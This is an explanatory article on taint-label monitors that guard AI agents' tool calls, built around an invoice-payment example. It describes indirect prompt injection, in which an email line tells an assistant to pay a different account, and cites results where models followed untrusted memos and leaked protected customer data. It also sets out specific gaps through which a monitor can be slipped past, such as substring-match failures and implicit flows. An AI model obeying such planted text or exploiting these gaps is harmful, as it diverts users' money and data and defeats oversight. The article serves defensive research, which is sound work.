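# Taint propagation at the tool call boundary for opaque tools

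## Agents, tools and labels for untrusted data

Taint propagation at the tool call boundary is a security technique for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling functions, known as tools, that read a mailbox, query a database, run a command or move money. Some of the data these tools fetch comes from strangers, who can write text that changes what the agent does next. To prevent this, a second program, the monitor, sits between the model and the tools. It marks as tainted every value that untrusted data may have influenced, including every value derived from a tainted one, and blocks any sensitive action that a tainted value would control.

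A monitor can track untrusted data accurately if it can watch each step of a computation. Many tools are opaque, which means the monitor can observe only the tool call boundary, where arguments enter the tool and the result returns. It has to determine how much to trust the result from that alone. In security engineering, integrity is the goal of keeping untrusted data from steering actions. Its counterpart, confidentiality, is the goal of keeping secret data from people who aren't allowed to read it.

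### The agent loop

A run begins when a user states a task. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model replies either with text for the user or with a request to call a tool with specific arguments. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that this request is only model output in a recognisable format, and that the application determines whether to execute it. At this point, the monitor allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. If the call goes ahead, the tool runs and its result enters the conversation as a new message. The application then queries the model again with the longer conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

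Take a company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers and gives it four tools.

| Tool | Arguments | Result | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_email | message number | sender, subject, text | untrusted source: anyone can write to the address |
| directory_lookup | supplier's name | bank account on file | company directory, which the finance staff maintain |
| convert_currency | amount, two currencies | converted amount | remote opaque service |
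| pay_invoice | account, amount | payment reference | sink: money leaves the company |

A supplier called Halden Paper emails an invoice for 1,200 dollars, and the company pays in euros. The user tells the agent to pay the invoice. The agent calls read_email to find the amount, gets Halden's account from directory_lookup, passes the amount to convert_currency, and calls pay_invoice with the account and the sum in euros.

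Suppose the email also ends with a line telling any assistant that processes it to ignore the directory and use a different account. The application feeds the whole conversation to the model as one string, so the line reaches the model by the same route as the user's request, and the model may obey it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will retrieve rather than talking to the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), separately lists a related attack in which the planted material contains no instructions, only false data, such as an attacker's value for a financial parameter. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none in an invoice with an inflated amount, for example. Taint applies to both attacks because the mark depends on where the data came from,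 not on its wording.

### Sources and sinks

The vocabulary comes from the analysis of ordinary software, which checks whether data from an untrusted *source* can reach a security-sensitive *sink*. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026), a study of the code analyser CodeQL, gives a field in a web request as an example of a source, and a function that opens a file or starts another program as an example of a sink. The analyser follows data from the source through assignments, function calls and operations such as joining strings. It stops at a *sanitizer*, a step that makes the data safe.

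In an agent, whole tools act as sources and sinks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) counts a tool as a sink if using it may have a security-relevant effect, such as sending email, running code or posting to a web address. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a narrower criterion, irreversible side effects, and pay_invoice meets both. For sources, *Agent-Sentry* distinguishes retrieval tools in general from those that return content written by someone outside the user's trust boundary. Both read_email and directory_lookup retrieve data, but only read_email is an untrusted source.

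A tool can be both a source and a sink. A web search is a source for integrity, because it returns text that anybody may have written, and a sink for confidentiality, because it sends the query outside the company, where a website's operator may observe it.

### Labels and how they combine

The monitor keeps its marks as labels. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, ordered T ⊑ U. This order means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. Raising a label means moving it towards U, so a higher label means less trust.

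When two values contribute to a third, the monitor combines their labels with an operation called the *join*, written ⊔, which keeps the more restrictive of the two:

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ T = U ⊔ U = U.

Data made from several inputs is untrusted if any one of them is untrusted. The grouping and order of the inputs don't affect the result, so the monitor can combine their labels one at a time as the inputs arrive.

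Labels have an effect only when something checks them. Under Costa and colleagues' policy, a call that takes a consequential action may proceed only if the join of all its labels is T. The join includes the labels of the arguments and the label of the request itself, which reflects what the model had read when it chose to make the call. If Halden's account is labeled T and the amount from the email is labeled U, the join is U and pay_invoice does not run without further authority.

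The general theory dates from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). The paper deals with secrecy, as in a military system where no program may move data from a top secret file into an unclassified one. It assigns every object to a security class and shows that, under a few natural assumptions, the classes form a lattice. A lattice here is a finite ordered set where any two elements have a least upper bound, the *join*, and a greatest lower bound, the *meet*.

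She argues for these assumptions on grounds of consistency. If a system lets a program copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, it must also let the program copy *a* to *c*, or anyone could split a forbidden transfer into two permitted ones. The join must lie at or above both of its operands. A system that permitted *c* := *a* + *b* but forbade *c* := *a* would be inconsistent, because running the first statement with *b* = 0 has the same effect as the second.

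Denning also defined the class of a result f(a₁, …, aₙ) as the join of the classes of a₁ to aₙ, *whatever f computes*. This simplified her model without loss of generality. It matters a great deal for agents because a monitor that cannot read a tool's code can label the tool's output only by a rule that does not depend on what the tool computes.

### The same machinery for secrets

The same theory works for confidentiality with different labels. A label can be the set of people who may read a value, and the join of two such sets is their intersection, since a text based on two documents should go only to people who could have read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about adding labels to the company's agent software, gives the example of a user, Alex, whose agent reads an email from Priya previewing quarterly sales and another from Marco, who may not see those figures yet.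 A reply that draws on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have included him and the agent could have sent the reply.

Integrity labels can also list the people who may have written a value. The join of two such labels is the union of their lists, because anyone who could write to either input could have contributed to the output.

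A system can give each value two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for whether it is private. Microsoft applies this to an attack on coding assistants in which someone opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. Once an agent has read both the issue and the private files, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting to a public channel. If the agent works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, the policy lets it finish on its own.

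Papers order labels differently. *APPA* (2026) puts the more restrictive labels at the bottom of the order and combines labels with the meet. Only the direction of the diagram changes; the combined label still takes the smaller audience and the lower degree of trust.

### What makes a tool opaque

A tool is opaque when the monitor cannot observe how data moves inside it. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transparent from opaque operations in JavaScript and Python programs. A transparent operation exposes its data flow through smaller operations that the analysis can follow one by one, while an opaque operation hides some of that flow. For both kinds, the analysis receives an event at entry, with the operation and its arguments, and another at exit, with the result. For an opaque agent tool, the monitor receives only these two events.

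Several quite different things end up in this category:

- A remote server runs on somebody else's machine. Many agents reach such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and convert_currency would be one of them.
- A closed binary runs locally, but the deployer has no source code for it and no practical way to trace data through the compiled program.
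- A tool built on another language model may have perfectly readable code around the model. Inside the model, though, every part of the input can affect every part of the output, and no line of code records which part did.
- A shell command arrives as one string, which can start any program on the machine and connect it to any other.

Whether a tool is opaque depends on the monitor as well as the tool. A short Python function is opaque to a monitor that does not instrument it, even if the deployer has read the code. A digital signature does not make a tool less opaque. It proves who published the code but, as Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, it does not prove anything about what the code does once it runs.

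The monitor has the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the time of each call, and therefore the order of all calls in the session. In a sample request from Microsoft's post, the tool is SendMessageToChannel, and its arguments specify a team, a channel, the message text and the text's format. The request carries one label for the call as a whole, untrusted and public, and another for the message text, trusted and readable by two named users. Labels can therefore apply to individual arguments and result fields that cross the boundary, but not to anything smaller. The monitor has no information about the files the tool opened, the servers it contacted or the data it kept from an earlier call.

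How much this ignorance matters depends on what the attacker controls. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the attacker controls only data that tools fetch from outside. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also let the attacker write the tool description. Their defender reads requests and results at the boundary but cannot instrument a tool's interior. Aun and colleagues go further and let the attacker write the tool's code.

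### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can influence an action in two ways. The first is an *explicit* flow, which copies or transforms the data into something the action uses. For example, the flow is explicit when the attacker's account number appears as an argument of pay_invoice. It is also explicit when the 1,200 dollar amount passes from the email through convert_currency into the payment, even though the conversion changes the digits.

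In an *implicit* flow, the data determines which action takes place. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) illustrates this with a program that sets *y* to 1 and then, if *x* is 0, sets *y* to 0. When *x* can only be 0 or 1, *y* ends up equal to *x*, even though no statement copies *x* into *y*.

The payments agent can produce the same effect. Suppose the user tells it to pay Halden 1,200 dollars if Halden confirms delivery by email. The amount comes from the user and the account from the directory, so no text from the email reaches pay_invoice. But whoever wrote the email has decided that the payment happens. An email that denies delivery has just as much influence, but then there is no payment for the monitor to check.

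The classic remedy, which Denning credits to Fenton, attaches a label to the program's current position as well as to its data. When the program enters a branch, the machine joins the condition's label to the position label, and everything the branch writes inherits the result. *SPA* (2026) does this for plans that an agent writes before acting, so every step in a loop over an untrusted list carries the list's label. The technique needs visible branches, so it doesn't work when a model picks its next call directly from the conversation, because the branch is then inside the model.

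### Two kinds of error

A *false negative* is a call that untrusted data controlled but the monitor allowed, because a label understated the data's influence. If the attacker's account number passes through a tool and comes back with the label T, pay_invoice runs and pays the attacker. A *false positive* is a harmless call that the monitor blocks, or sends to a person for approval, because a label overstates the influence of untrusted data. For example, the user might type the amount and the account might come from the directory, while the agent has opened Halden's email only to archive it. If the monitor cannot rule out that the email shaped the payment, it will hold the payment up.

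No design removes both errors. Denning and Denning showed that it is undecidable whether any execution of a program can produce a forbidden flow, because a general method for deciding this would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem). They also cite Jones and Lipton's result that no mechanism can reject all of a program's insecure executions and no others. Denning and Denning's method therefore rejects every program that *specifies* a forbidden flow, even if the offending statement can never run because it requires *x* to be both zero and non-zero.

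Earlier run-time mechanisms could read the program, and some, including Fenton's, used its structure to work out which inputs flowed into which outputs. A simpler type ignored the structure and required that every input be allowed to flow into every output, even where an output depended on only some of the inputs. This was easy to build but refused more than necessary. A monitor is in much the same position with an opaque tool, because it can't see how the tool uses its inputs. To avoid missing any real influence, it has to count every possible one, including some that won't be real. This policy is called *conservative over-approximation*.

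## The rule applied at each tool call

The boundary rule is a conservative over-approximation that gives a tool's output the join of the labels of everything the tool may have read. Denning's rule for functions already covers the arguments. A tool can also read stored data outside its arguments, such as a mailbox or a file, so the boundary rule adds the labels of that data. It also adds the label of the request, because an attacker who causes a call has influenced the outcome even if every argument is clean.

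Costa and colleagues give the most exact statement of the rule in Algorithm 4, part of their agent system, FIDES. They model a tool as a function that takes the arguments and a datastore shared by all tools, and returns a result and an updated datastore.

### One call in order

The deployer gives the monitor a label τ(x) for every stored item x, and two sets for each tool f. The read set R(f) contains every stored item that f may read, and the write set W(f) contains every stored item that f may change. Both sets cover all possible calls to f, so a particular call may touch only a few of the items.

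When the model requests a call to f with n arguments, the monitor takes five steps:

1. It collects the label of the request, ℓ_call, and the labels of the arguments, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ.
2. It checks those labels against the policy for f. If the check fails, the tool does not run.
3. It runs the tool and receives the result.
4. It labels the result with the join of ℓ_call, the argument labels and the labels of everything in R(f).
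5. It gives every item in W(f) the same label as the result.

If R(f) contains x₁ to xₖ, the label in step 4 is

ℓ_result = ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ τ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ τ(xₖ).

Somebody has to choose the initial labels. Costa and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. AgentDojo comes without labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targets it. One attack through an email body therefore makes all email bodies untrusted. A deployer has no such list of attacks and must judge each field by who can write to it. A sender's address may be trustworthy if the mail server has authenticated it.

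The rule supplies labels, and the policy in step 2 determines which calls are allowed with those labels. The payments company uses the strict policy, which requires the request and every argument to be trusted. In their benchmark runs, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for tools that send money, change a password or delete a file, which required a trusted request but ignored the labels of the arguments. Under that policy, an account number from an email could reach pay_invoice, as long as the model had not read the email before it chose to pay. Algorithm 4 stops the run when a check fails. In the benchmark, the monitor instead reported the failure to the model in place of a tool result, and the agent could try something else.

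With an opaque tool, the monitor cannot determine which inputs affected which field of the result, so it gives every field the full join. Algorithm 4 treats the language model the same way, labeling its reply with the join of the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in the query.

### When nobody knows the read set

The company has no list of what convert_currency reads. The remote server might keep earlier requests, take its exchange rates from a public page or pass the request on to another firm. An accurate read set would have to include everything the server can reach, and strangers may have written some of it. The join is therefore U on every call, whatever the labels of the arguments.

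Leaving R(f) empty for an undescribed tool would be a mistake, because an empty read set is a strong claim that the tool uses nothing except its arguments. The monitor would then label the output T whenever the arguments were T, and the deployer would have exempted the tool without deciding to.

*APPA* separates the two reasons for distrust. A tool without a description contributes the label *Unknown*, which is neither trusted nor untrusted, and the tool's output can pass through intermediate work without blocking anything. When a sensitive call depends on that output, the monitor looks for a registered procedure that can assign it a definite label, up to a limit the deployer set in advance. If there is none, the call fails. An unresolved Unknown therefore has the same effect at the sink as U, but the deployer can see from the error message that a description is missing and can fix that.

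### The payments agent, call by call

The table shows three runs of the payments agent. The company has described three of its tools: read_email reads the mailbox (U), directory_lookup reads the directory (T), and pay_invoice reads the payment records (T). The request label is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far. Each argument keeps the label of the value it came from. The table takes these argument labels as given, but in practice the monitor has to work them out, because the model writes the arguments itself.

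In run A, the user asks the agent to pay the emailed invoice, and the agent obeys the planted line about a different account. In run B, the user types "pay Halden Paper 1,200 dollars". In run C, the user types "pay Halden Paper 1,080 euros", which is the same sum at an exchange rate of 0.90 euros per dollar.

| Run | Call | Request | Arguments | Stored data it may read | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
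| A | read_email(message 7) | T | T | mailbox: U | runs | U |
| A | convert_currency(1,200 from the email) | U | U | unknown: U | runs | U |
| A | pay_invoice(account from the email, 1,080) | U | U, U | payment records: T | blocked, correctly | none |
| B | directory_lookup(Halden Paper) | T | T | directory: T | runs | T |
| B | convert_currency(1,200 from the user) | T | T | unknown: U | runs | U |
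| B | pay_invoice(account on file, 1,080) | U | T, U | payment records: T | blocked, false positive | none |
| C | directory_lookup(Halden Paper) | T | T | directory: T | runs | T |
| C | pay_invoice(account on file, 1,080 from the user) | T | T, T | payment records: T | runs | T |

The block in run A stops a theft. The monitor would also have stopped the payment if the agent had used the account on file, because the amount would still have carried the email's taint label. That label would be accurate, since whoever wrote the email set the amount.

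In run B, the user chose the amount and the directory supplied the account. If the currency service multiplies by a rate from a reliable feed, no untrusted data affected the payment and the block is a false positive. However, the monitor would have the same evidence if an attacker had planted the number 1,080 on the server. Run C makes the same payment without the service, and it goes through.

### Why the label is never too low

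Take one call and let A be the set of inputs that the rule counts: the request, the arguments and the items in R(f). Let I be the set of inputs that really influenced the result. The tool computes its result from its arguments and the datastore, and R(f) contains every stored item it may read, so I is a subset of A. Adding inputs to a join can only raise it, so

⊔I ⊑ ⊔A = ℓ_result.

With two labels, the result is U if any real influence is U. The argument extends to a whole run because, if every label is high enough before a call, the result's label is also high enough, and the monitor can use that label as an input to the next call.

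The proof holds only if I is a subset of A. It fails if a tool keeps state from an earlier call and R(f) omits that state. It also fails if a hostile author writes an account number into the tool's code, because the number then reaches the result without passing through any untrusted input. Costa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers control only data. Where that assumption doesn't hold, the monitor has to count the code as an untrusted input on every call.

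### Items that a tool may write but leaves alone

The induction also needs the stored items to have high enough labels after the call, which Algorithm 4 does not guarantee. Step 5 replaces the old label of each item in W(f) with ℓ_result. This is correct if the tool overwrites the item, but W(f) includes items that the tool might not write.

Suppose the company adds a tool, save_note(slot, text), with two slots. Slot 2 holds text from Halden's email and has the label U. The user asks the agent to save a reminder in slot 1. The tool reads nothing from storage and every other label is T, so ℓ_result is T. The tool can write to either slot, so both are in W(save_note), and the algorithm labels both T. Slot 2 still contains the stranger's text, and the next tool that reads it will return that text as trusted.

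Costa and colleagues describe the new label as a sound over-approximation. In their appendix, they define how the agent takes a step and the security property they want, but they don't prove the property for Algorithm 4 or discuss items that a tool leaves unchanged. The algorithm does handle these items correctly under one reading of R(f). In their model a tool returns a complete new datastore, so an unchanged item is an output copied from the old value. If "may read" includes this copying, slot 2 belongs in R(save_note) and keeps the label U. However, the tool's confirmation message then also becomes U, although it contains nothing from the note.

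It is more precise to change step 5, so that the monitor joins the two labels instead of replacing one with the other:

τ′(x) = τ(x) ⊔ ℓ_result for every x in W(f).

Replacement then remains safe only for items that the tool overwrites completely on every call.

Relabeling only the items that changed would not be enough. A tool might read Halden's email and remove a hold on the supplier's account if the email confirms delivery. If the email doesn't confirm delivery, the hold stays, and whoever wrote the email has determined that too. This is the same implicit flow as in Denning and Denning's program, where *y* keeps its old value because of *x*. The item needs the new label even though the tool never wrote to it.

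Li and colleagues' monitor creates a new version of a stored item only after the tool confirms a declared write, and the new version inherits the labels of that call's inputs. Slot 2 would keep its old version and label, so the error in Algorithm 4 cannot occur. But the hold on the supplier's account would also keep its old label, so the monitor would not record the email's influence on it.

### Why no lower default is safe

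Any more lenient default, such as labeling a result T if it looks harmless, is unsafe for at least one opaque tool, though a designer who wants fewer false positives might prefer it.

Suppose one tool returns its input text unchanged, and another ignores its input and always returns "1,080". If both receive the text "1,080" from an untrusted email, both return "1,080". The monitor observes the same arguments and the same result, so any rule based on those observations must assign both results the same label. That label has to be U, because the email's author chose what the copying tool returned. U is a false positive for the tool that ignores its input, but a monitor that can't tell the tools apart can't avoid it.

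A tool's result can depend on its input without resembling it. For any input v and result r, a tool could return r when the input is v and something else otherwise. Its result depends on the input, but a single run with v looks the same as a run of a tool that always returns r. For the same reason, searching the result for pieces of the input cannot show that the input had no influence. Li and colleagues search outgoing calls for secrets in this way, including secrets encoded in base64, hexadecimal and a few other formats. They acknowledge that their search misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments.

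More runs can show that a tool's output depends on its input, if the result changes when only the input does. But a tool that has returned the same result every time may still copy the next input into its output. Only a test of every possible input in every possible state would rule that out.

This reasoning applies separately to each argument and each item in R(f), so for each one, some possible tool fits the observed run and returns a result that depends on it. A default that is safe for all these tools must be at least as high as the label of every argument and item, and the lowest such label is the join of those labels. The request label accounts for the fact that a result exists. The boundary rule therefore assigns the lowest label that is safe given the monitor's evidence. Safely assigning a lower one would require further evidence, such as a trustworthy description of what the tool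 does.

### Evidence from before the tool runs

Li and colleagues prove a limit on reviews before installation, which might seem to supply that evidence. Their proof concerns confidentiality and also relies on two cases that look identical. A gate reviews a skill, a tool description or an MCP interface before use. For each point where data can leave the system, the gate either keeps checking calls or stops.

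Their example is a mail skill whose code always sends whatever body the model supplies. In the safe version, the skill's written instructions give the model a fixed template for the body, while in the malicious version they tell it to copy in a password from the conversation. The code and interface are the same in both versions, so reviewing the code gives the same result for both.

To define a sound gate, the authors compare two situations that differ only in the value of a secret. The data leaving through each exit then has two probability distributions, one for each secret. The gate is sound if the probabilities that these distributions give to any event never differ by more than a small amount δ. Theorem 1 has two conditions:

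- The reviewer's evidence leads to the same judgment on a safe version and a leaking version.
- The attacker can create a situation in which the leaking version exceeds δ once the checks are gone.

Under these conditions, a sound gate that relies only on this evidence must keep checking both versions, provided that it treats the other exits as before. The same judgment produces the same decision, so a gate that stopped checking the safe version would also stop checking the leaking one and would no longer be sound.

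The theorem is more conditional than the argument about the copying tool, because anyone who applies it must first show that the type of review in question cannot distinguish a safe version of the tool from a leaking one. For a completely opaque tool, such a pair always exists. The theorem also allows for better evidence. Li and colleagues show that the gate can safely stop checking an exit if two conditions hold: the code's output does not depend on the secret once its inputs are fixed, and the model's choice of inputs does not depend on the secret either. A library call with arguments fixed in the code meets both conditions. The mail skill fails the second, because the model writes the body from whatever is in the conversation. Even a complete review of a tool's code cannot show what the model will put into it.

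According to the paper, the monitor should decide whether to allow each call immediately before it runs. That is the only point at which the monitor has the actual arguments, a record of what the agent has read and the user's authenticated request, and can still stop the call.

### Tracking inside the tool

Older systems such as TaintDroid (2010), for smartphones, and libdft (2012), for ordinary software, avoided the problem by tracking data inside the program. Both *instrument* the program, which means they add code that moves labels along with the data as the program runs. Suppose convert_currency also took a memo and never used it. An instrumented version would give the result only the labels of the amount and the exchange rate, while the boundary rule has to include the memo's label too.

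Li and colleagues record only the declared inputs and outputs because agents repeatedly send data to services that nobody can instrument. Their monitor builds a graph with arrows from every argument to the call and from the call to every returned value. If any argument comes from an untrusted source, there is a path from that source to every result. This is the boundary rule expressed with paths instead of joins. The one exception is a value that the tool's adapter certifies as having passed through unchanged.

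One advantage of the boundary rule over instrumentation is that it covers implicit flows inside a tool without having to find them. For example, if a tool returns "yes" when an email contains the word "approved", a tracker that follows only copied data would label the answer T, because "yes" is a constant in the tool's code. The boundary rule labels it U, because the email was among the inputs.

Li and colleagues ran an instrumented tracker on AgentDojo as a reference point. The table gives the success rate of the most effective type of attack, followed by the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

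| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100% / 73.8% |
| Instrumented tracker | 1.0% / 29.8% | 33.3% / 54.0% | 55.0% / 56.0% |
| Full monitor of Li and colleagues | 0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

These figures don't show that tracking at the boundary beats tracking inside the tool, because the full monitor also checks whether the user's request authorises each effect and can release a call that the graph alone would block.

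A separate test of the monitor's components comes closer to measuring the boundary rule by itself. On 198 AgentDojo cases with the Qwen model, the graph check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. Adding the authorisation check raised task completion to 65.2%, and still no attacks succeeded. On 60 cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, the graph check alone reduced both successful attacks (from 25.0%) and completed tasks (from 66.7%) to zero. Adding the authorisation check raised task completion to 36.7%, but 1.7% of attacks succeeded.

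The graph check also tracks secrets, so not all of this loss comes from untrusted data. The test varied the parts of the monitor but not the tools, so it can't separate the loss due to opacity from the loss due to blocking in general. It was also a single run with one model. Still, the drop on AgentDojo is large enough to suggest that a monitor needs more than the boundary rule to be usable.

### Tools that read and act in one call

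In Algorithm 4, the policy check in step 2 uses only the labels of the request and the arguments. Step 4 brings in the labels of the stored data after the tool has run. This order causes no problem when one tool reads the email and another makes the payment, because the untrusted label exists before the payment tool runs.

Suppose the company adds pay_from_email(message number), which opens a message, finds the account and the amount, and pays. The user supplies the message number, so the request and the argument are both T and the check passes. The tool then reads the attacker's account number from the message and sends the money there. The monitor correctly labels the payment reference U, but only after the payment has been made.

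*APPA* closes this gap with a *prospective check*, which computes the label that a call would produce and applies the policy to that label before the tool runs. Every tool has a contract that declares the label its output is expected to contribute. The monitor combines this with the current label of the agent's context and checks the combination. In the notation used here, the payment may go ahead only if

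ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ τ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ τ(xₖ) = T.

The mailbox is in the read set of pay_from_email, so the join is U and the monitor blocks the call before any money moves.

In the paper's example, a tool called share_legal_packet reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call. A monitor that checks only the label before the call will allow it, because the agent has not read anything confidential yet. Proposition 4 states that, for some tools and starting labels, this check permits a call that the prospective check blocks. One such tool is enough to prove this, so the share_legal_packet example suffices.

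The prospective check relies on the tool's contract, but a remote service may return something that its contract doesn't mention. *APPA* therefore checks the actual result before it enters the model's context. This second check protects later calls, but it cannot undo an email or payment the tool has already sent. If the tool has no contract, the boundary rule treats its read set as unknown, and the monitor blocks every call in which the tool would take a sensitive action.

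The prospective check can also produce false positives, because the declared label describes what the tool returns, and some of that may arrive only after the action is complete. If the bank adds a free-text message from the recipient to each payment reference, the output of pay_invoice is U, and the check would block a payment even if the user had typed both the account and the amount. To avoid this, the contract would have to list what the tool reads before it acts separately from what it returns afterwards.

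### Explicit secrecy and implicit flows

Costa and colleagues claim that their algorithm satisfies *explicit secrecy*. The sequence of steps an agent takes in a run, held fixed, defines a function g that turns the starting datastore into the final one. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for any two starting datastores d₁ and d₂ with the same public data but different secrets, g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data. Someone who can see every change to the public items then learns nothing about the secrets from the data itself.

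The definition also applies to integrity if we replace "public" with "trusted" and "secret" with "untrusted". Changing the untrusted data then cannot change any trusted item, as long as the agent takes the same steps.

Explicit secrecy does not account for which steps the agent takes. It compares datastores only under the same sequence of calls, but when a payment depends on Halden's emailed confirmation, different emails lead to different sequences. It also excludes timing and the length of network messages. Blocked calls can reveal information too, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system leaves this channel open.

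*Non-interference* is a stronger property that would also cover implicit flows. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive for agents. Once a tool that may read secret data had run, the monitor would have to forbid every tool that may write public data.

The strict policy catches some implicit flows because it also checks the request label. If the model has read Halden's email before it decides to pay, the request is labeled U and the monitor blocks the payment. The policy still misses the case where the email leads the model not to pay, because there is no payment call to check.

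The formal definition is narrower than Algorithm 4 in one respect, because it fixes the arguments of every call along with the steps of a run. If one tool returns an account number and the model copies it into the next call, the definition treats the number as a constant, even if it came from an attacker. Algorithm 4 labels that argument, so the monitor can still block the call, but this protection depends on whether the label reflects where the model got the number.

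## How the monitor labels arguments that the model writes

The boundary rule joins the labels of a call's arguments, so each argument must be labeled correctly. A language model writes these arguments, and the model is also opaque. When the model requests pay_invoice with an account number and the amount 1,080, the monitor receives two values and no record of which messages they came from. If the account number came from an attacker's email and the monitor labels it T, the proof that labels are never too low no longer holds, and the error carries over to the label of the tool's result.

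The monitor can supply the missing label in three ways. It can give every argument the label of the whole conversation, search each argument for text from untrusted results, or estimate which earlier messages influenced the call.

### Giving every argument the context label

The *context label* is the join of the labels of everything in the model's conversation so far. Costa and colleagues use it in Algorithm 5, which describes the part of the agent that decides what to do with each new message. This part stores the conversation and one label for it, and works as follows:

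1. When a message arrives, it adds the message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the stored one.
2. If the message came from the user or a tool, it sends the whole conversation to the model. The model's reply gets the label of the conversation.
3. If the message is a reply that requests a tool, it issues the call and copies the reply's label onto the request and onto every argument.

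If the conversation has the label ℓ_ctx, then ℓ_call = ℓ₁ = … = ℓₙ = ℓ_ctx, and the boundary rule reduces to

ℓ_result = ℓ_ctx ⊔ τ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ τ(xₖ).

Under Algorithm 5, arguments no longer have separate labels. They always have the same label as the request, so a policy that requires a trusted request is equivalent to one that also requires trusted arguments.

Suppose the user tells the payments agent, "Summarise Halden's latest email, then pay Halden Paper 1,080 euros." The email is an ordinary message about delivery times.

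| Call | Actual origin of the arguments | Label on request and arguments | Stored data | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_email(message 7) | user | T | mailbox: U | runs | U |
| directory_lookup(Halden Paper) | user | U | directory: T | runs | U |
| pay_invoice(account on file, 1,080) | directory and user | U | payment records: T | blocked, false positive | none |

After the first call, the conversation contains the email, so the conversation's label is U, and no later message can lower it. The monitor therefore labels the supplier's name U even though the user typed it, and this taints the directory's result too. The payment would have gone through if the user had asked for it before the summary.

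Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to read the top three emails and send them to someone on Slack. The user's request determines the tool and the recipient, and only the text of the message depends on the emails. Algorithm 5 labels the tool, the recipient and the text U, so a policy that requires trusted calls blocks the task.

The paper calls this labeling sound but possibly "overly conservative". It is sound because the model computes its reply, including every argument, from the conversation and the tool descriptions. The join therefore includes the label of anything that influenced an argument, whether the model copied it, translated it or only took it into account.

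This argument holds only if everything the model receives is labeled correctly. Algorithm 5 labels the tool descriptions trusted. If an attacker may have written one, as Li and colleagues allow, that description needs the label U, and so does every call the model makes, including the first. The same applies to stored memories that the application adds to the conversation.

### Searching arguments for untrusted text

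Value matching avoids this spread by labeling an argument U only if it contains recognisable text from an untrusted result. zeptoclaw, a small personal AI assistant, does this in its taint module. The comments in version 0.9.1 describe the method as "pragmatic substring matching rather than full data-flow analysis".

When a tool returns, the module labels the output based on the tool's name. Output from the three built-in web tools gets the label *ExternalNetwork*, as does output from any plugin or MCP tool that the deployer has not exempted. The module stores the first 200 bytes of each labeled output as a snippet. Before the agent runs a shell command, the module converts the command's arguments to a single JSON string and blocks the command if the string contains a complete snippet.

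In one of the module's tests, a web page consists only of a command that downloads and runs a script from evil.com. When the agent tries to run the same command, the module blocks it. But if the command were in the middle of a 500-character page and the model copied it exactly, without the text around it, the module would let it run. The module searches the arguments for the whole snippet, which is the first 200 bytes of the page, and never for part of it.

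The monitor also misses any copied snippet that contains a line break, even if the model copies the entire page. The conversion to JSON replaces the line break with a backslash followed by the letter n, while the stored snippet keeps the original line break, so the two can never match.

Short outputs cause the opposite error. If a plugin returns only "0", the module blocks every later shell command that contains a zero. The module avoids the extreme case by not storing empty outputs, since every string contains the empty string.

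For secrets, the module searches the full output for nine prefixes that commonly begin passwords and access keys, and stores each prefix it finds with up to 20 characters that follow. An agent that copies only the key out of a long document will then trigger a match.

zeptoclaw does not apply the boundary rule, because it never uses the labels of a tool's inputs to label its output. If a built-in tool rewrites text from a web page, the new text has no label. The payments company would get little protection from the module. Its list of sinks has four entries (running a shell command, two ways of making a web request, and sending a message), so pay_invoice would run unchecked. Adding it to the list wouldn't help much, because an account number and an amount are too short to contain 200 bytes of an email.

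### Matching known values instead of snippets

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a stricter monitor that protects confidentiality by searching for particular protected values. In the experiment, an agent preparing a product offer can see a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but may not pass on any of them. In most sessions, an untrusted memo tells the model that the offer needs these details. The model copied at least one of them into the tool's arguments in 60 of 120 sessions across five models. When the prompt included a rule restricting their use, this still happened in 40 of 90 sessions.

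The monitor examines a call after the model has written it and before the tool runs. It rejects unknown tools and any fields that the tool is not allowed to receive. It then searches every remaining argument value for exact protected values, planted marker strings, and the outputs of calculations that the deployer has registered. When it finds a match, it checks whether that information may go to this destination, in this field and for this purpose.

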